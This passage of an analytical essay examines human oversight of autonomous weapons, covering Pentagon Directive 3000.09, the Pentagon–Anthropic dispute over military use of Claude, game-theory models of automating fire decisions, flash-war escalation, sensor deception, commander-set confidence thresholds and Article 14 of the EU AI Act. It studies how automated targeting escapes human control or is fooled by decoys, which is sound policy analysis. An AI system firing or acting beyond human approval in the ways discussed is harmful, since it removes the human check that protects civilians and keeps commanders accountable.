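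On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon could have finished one without announcing it.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved a defence bill on 10 June that stresses human judgment while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. The bill would forbid the military from letting AI decide on the use of a nuclear weapon, and would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law. It would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks, again without saying what those are. A president acting alone can replace a directive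 but not a law, and Horowitz told NOTUS that he worries less about the directive than about the lack of a law that puts a person at the centre of decisions to use force.

Two other steps in September concerned the speed of bureaucracy. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on the 30th, saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". A memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) gives 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability. Two days before the announcement, Hegseth had signed a memo on defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside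 the risk of using a counter-drone system, and that lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need.

Neither step changes who approves a shot. An army can buy drones in a month instead of five years and still have a person approve every strike, so Hegseth's complaint about procurement is not an argument for removing that person. But faster procurement can affect human oversight, because Directive 3000.09 relies mostly on reviews before a weapon enters service. If the reviewers have less time or more weapons to review, the capacity test applies to them.

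### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, were in a dispute partly over whether the military could use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted to keep a contractual ban on this use and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its spokesman said that it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. The Pentagon later labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

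According to their public statements, neither side wanted Claude to run a fully autonomous weapon at that time, but they disagreed about who should be able to rule it out.

The Pentagon has a good argument that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how a country fights, and that a commander cannot depend on a tool whose supplier may object during an operation. Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier knows how its product fails, and that "lawful" is a weak requirement when the main directive does not say how much human judgment is enough. The two could have addressed reliability, at least, without settling who has the authority, by agreeing on a test, such as how often a model mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones under jamming, and on the score a weapon would need.

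According to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the administration's June memorandum orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. This removes one possible check on autonomous weapons, so the wording of the updated directive matters more.

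### The competitive argument

The retired Marine general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain used the word "hyperwar" in 2017 for fighting in which people have almost no part in the OODA loop. In RSIS's *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025), Michael Raska, a defence scholar in Singapore, similarly expects that within two decades highly autonomous loops will run far faster than people can respond. He expects groups of uncrewed aircraft to make decisions together and manoeuvre before an enemy can detect them and respond. He cites Ukraine, where software takes seconds to go through drone footage that might take a person hours.

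The strongest version of the argument is that waiting for human approval can lose a fight even when the person giving it judges the situation perfectly. Suppose two groups of 100 drones meet. Each drone can fire once per volley, has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the drone it aims at, and aims at a different one from its neighbours. If one side's drones fire at once while the other's wait a few seconds for approval, the first volley destroys 50. The remaining 50 fire back and destroy 25. The first side's 75 then destroy about 37, and the 12 or 13 survivors destroy about six before the next volley destroys them. The first side ends with about 69 drones and the other with none, although the drones were identical.

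That fight has no civilians, no decoys and no doubt about who the enemy is. Under those conditions, an army that requires a person to approve each shot will lose, and opponents of autonomous weapons should admit this.

A simple game shows what follows when two rivals both reason this way. Each side either keeps human approval or automates. In each cell, the first number is what side A gets and the second is what side B gets.

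| | B keeps approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps approval, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by not. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and 1 by not. Automating is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both automate and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both kept approval.

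Now suppose that automating also causes accidents, such as attacks on a side's own aircraft, and that these cost the side that automates 2.

| | B keeps approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A automates** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Keeping human approval is now better for each side, whatever the other does. Automating raises a side's payoff by 1 in either column of the first table, so a loss from accidents greater than 1 makes it the worse choice.

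In both tables, A's best choice is the same whether or not B automates, so "our rivals are doing it" is not a reason for either choice. It can become a reason if the payoffs change. If a side gets 0 instead of 1 when only its rival automates, and accidents lower the payoff of a side that automates by 1.5, A should keep approval when B keeps it, since 3 beats 2.5, but automate when B automates, since 0.5 beats 0. Each side then needs to know what the other is doing, and inspections or a treaty could keep both at 3.

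The outcome also depends on who suffers from the accidents. Suppose each side that automates still causes 2 points of harm, but only 0.5 falls on that side and 1.5 falls on its rival. Automating is again the better choice for each side, because it gains 1 point and loses only 0.5. Both sides then automate and end up with 0, which is worse than in the game without accidents. An army has good reasons to avoid shooting down its own pilots, but fewer to avoid risks that fall mainly on someone else.

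### What automation gains and what rivals have fielded

Automation greatly improves missile defence, and few people dispute this. The case is much weaker for weapons that attack, and the war in Ukraine supports it less than it seems to. Many drones there guide themselves in the last part of their flight because jamming has cut the radio link to the operator. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their course if they lost the signal. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could likewise pursue a target that a person had chosen. In these cases, the problem is that the operator loses contact with the drone, not that the operator reacts too slowly. Jamming is a good reason to let a drone finish an attack that a person has approved, but a weaker reason to let it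 choose whom to attack.

There is also little evidence about how much harm accidents do. The Patriot accidents of 2003 show that the harm can be real, but that system is old and defended against missiles. No army publishes how often its newer attack drones hit the wrong target. Any claim that the harm from accidents is above or below 1 in the game is therefore a guess.

The clearest case from a rival is the V2U, a Russian drone that can reportedly find, choose and attack targets with no operator. Ukrainian intelligence described it after Russia deployed it in February 2025. Ukraine has examined more Russian drones than anyone else, but it is at war with Russia and has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Even if the V2U can choose its own target, a person may still choose one for it before it flies.

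In a much-cited earlier case, a 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that hunted retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts therefore called the drones fully autonomous, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a person carries out the strikes. Israel's Harpy, by contrast, has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s. It seeks out a type of radio signal that few civilian objects send, so it is a poor guide to weapons that must tell a soldier from a farmer.

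None of these examples comes from China, the rival that American planners worry about most. They show that autonomous weapons exist and that some states will use them, but not that any state has won a campaign by removing human approval or that rivals have generally removed it.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would also be difficult to check. The American company Anduril makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, yet in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision on each target. Whether a weapon like that is autonomous depends on its settings and its orders. This makes compliance harder to verify than a limit on the number of missiles, because an inspector can't tell by examining a drone whether it will later be used without human approval.

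### Escalation, deception and blame

Opponents of the competitive argument worry most about two automated forces reacting to each other. White, a senior official at the US Army War College, compares this to the 2010 flash crash in *Untying the OODA Loop* (August 2026). In his scenario, one side's system mistakes a sensor fault for an attack and fires. The other side's system responds, and both sides enter what he calls an "algorithmic flash war" before any leader knows a crisis has begun.

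The danger depends on how likely each side is to reply. Suppose each strike has a 90 per cent chance of triggering an automatic reply. One mistaken strike then leads to an average of ten strikes, counting the first. If the chance is 50 per cent, the average is two. If the side that made the mistake still replies 90 per cent of the time, but people on the other side check first and reply only 10 per cent of the time, the average is about 1.2. Human checks on one side are therefore enough to stop most of these exchanges, even if the other side replies almost every time.

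That is an argument for restraint even without a treaty, but if the first strike was a real attack, the side that holds back loses time. The comparison with markets is also weaker than White suggests, because nobody can halt two armies at once the way an exchange halts trading.

A second objection is that an enemy can deceive an automated system by showing its sensors a false pattern that makes it act as the enemy wants. People can be deceived too, as the Germans were in 1944, but software gives the deceiver more advantages. Thousands of drones may share the same weakness, and an enemy who captures one can test decoys on it until one works, which isn't possible with a human commander. Raska adds that an enemy might hack the system.

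He also asks whether the developer, the commander or the government would be responsible for a mistake. The Pentagon told NOTUS that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, never with the software, and the directive requires those who authorise or operate a weapon to follow the law of war. This position is clear, but it can be unfair in practice. An operator who had three seconds and a screen showing the word "missile" did not really choose. If an army blames that person, the officials who approved the weapon and the commander who sent it have less reason to be careful.

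### Limits that commanders set in advance

White accepts that people will make much of the decision before the fight. He thinks the OODA loop is turning into what he calls "predict-act". Software first merges observing and orienting into recognising, then begins to predict what an enemy will do, and finally acts as soon as its confidence in a prediction passes a set level. He says Aegis (the combat system on the *Vincennes*) and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence are already at this last stage. The commander decides beforehand under what conditions the machine will fire, instead of deciding during the fight whether to fire.

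He would have commanders set those confidence levels. In a tense stand-off short of war, where a wrong shot could start one, the machine would need near-certainty before acting, but it could act on less when defending against a fast attack. Automatic "circuit-breakers" would alert commanders to signs of deception. In uncertain cases, the system would default to defending itself or standing by. Teams would try to fool their own side's AI before an enemy did, and staff would face surprise tests in which they had to work out by hand how a machine had arrived at its plan.

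The calculation for isolating a laptop also applies here. If a mistaken shot would do 99 times as much harm as failing to fire at a real attacker, the machine should fire only when the target is at least 99 per cent likely to be an attacker.

Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, proposed a related idea in 2023 called the "advance control directive". She based it on the advance care directive in medicine, in which a patient writes down which treatments to give if the patient can no longer speak. A commander would authorise a weapon's actions ahead of time, after careful thought, for situations that will unfold too quickly for a person to follow or too slowly for anyone to keep paying attention.

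Such a document would help with accountability because it would record who permitted what and on what information. An investigator could ask why a commander accepted 80 per cent confidence near a town, which is a much better question than why an operator failed to react in three seconds. The medical comparison is flawed, however, because patients make decisions about their own bodies, whereas a commander decides what may happen to people who never agreed to the directive and may not be combatants.

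Some of this is already American policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to finish its engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else to stop or request operator input. White mainly adds the confidence levels, the default of restraint, and the idea that setting such limits is the commander's central job rather than a technical detail for engineers.

White's default of restraint is his best proposal for a crisis but his riskiest for a war, because if a battery stands by whenever its sensor data is unclear, an enemy will disrupt the sensors and then attack. White would handle this by lowering the confidence required to fire once fighting starts, but somebody would then have to recognise, possibly within minutes, that the crisis has become a war.

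### When conditions change

A limit fixed in advance depends on assumptions about where the weapon will operate. Suppose developers test a system on a set of objects, half of them hostile, and find that when it reports 99 per cent confidence, it is right 99 times in 100. The commander sets the limit at 99 per cent. The army then sends the system to a busy strait where only one object in 1,000 is hostile. If the software still weighs evidence as it did in the tests, a report of 99 per cent confidence will be right only about 9 per cent of the time. About ten out of 11 shots will be mistakes, even though the machine has not malfunctioned and the commander's limit is still in force.

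A reader raised this sort of problem in a comment below White's article, describing confidence as "calcified history" because it reflects the data, labels and assumptions of months or years before. Raising the limit to 99.9 per cent would bring the system back to being right only half the time. It would be better to adjust the software for the new place, or to have it halt when its inputs no longer resemble those it was tested on. The directive requires monitoring for such changes, but it doesn't say how soon someone must notice them.

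A target can also change after a person approves the strike. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends drones against a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the original approval lets the drones hunt for the tanks one by one, or whether the commander would be responsible if the drones hit something else.

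Tanks moving at 30 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within ten kilometres of their starting point after 20 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After five minutes they can be at most two and a half kilometres away, an area of about 20 square kilometres. Cutting the approval time to a quarter therefore cuts the search area to a sixteenth, along with the number of farms and villages in it. An approval that expires after five minutes doesn't slow the attack itself, but some drones will fly home or destroy themselves without hitting anything.

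Advance control is good enough for a ship's gun that fires only at objects approaching at several times the speed of sound, because very little else approaches that fast and the gun's task takes seconds. It works much less well for a swarm that searches a populated area for hours, because a commander can't list in advance everything that might make an attack wrong, such as soldiers surrendering or a family sheltering beside a tank. For those missions, someone should have to renew the approval at intervals, using a recent picture of the area. Where jamming makes that impossible, the commander should have to send the swarm somewhere with fewer civilians or give it a narrower task.

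### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has taken a different approach to civilian software. Its AI Act treats some uses as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing who can get a loan. Article 14 requires suppliers to design systems for these uses so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar.

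Like the Pentagon's directive, Article 14 does not generally require approval of each decision. It comes closest with software that identifies people at a distance, such as by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for the police and border authorities. The important difference from White's approach is that Article 14 requires oversight while the software is in use, so a bank that carefully set a threshold in January would still need somebody who could overrule the software in June.

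Neither Article 14 nor the directive sets a response time, which is a weakness in both. A stop button easily passes the latency test for a loan decision that the bank can reverse next week, but it may fail the test for software that controls part of a power grid.

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its guarantee that a person can intervene will therefore protect a European whom software rejects for a job, but not someone whom military software marks as a target. The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses like hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by safety laws. The delay had little to do with the need to act faster than an opponent, and came about because the technical standards that would tell companies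 how to comply were not ready.
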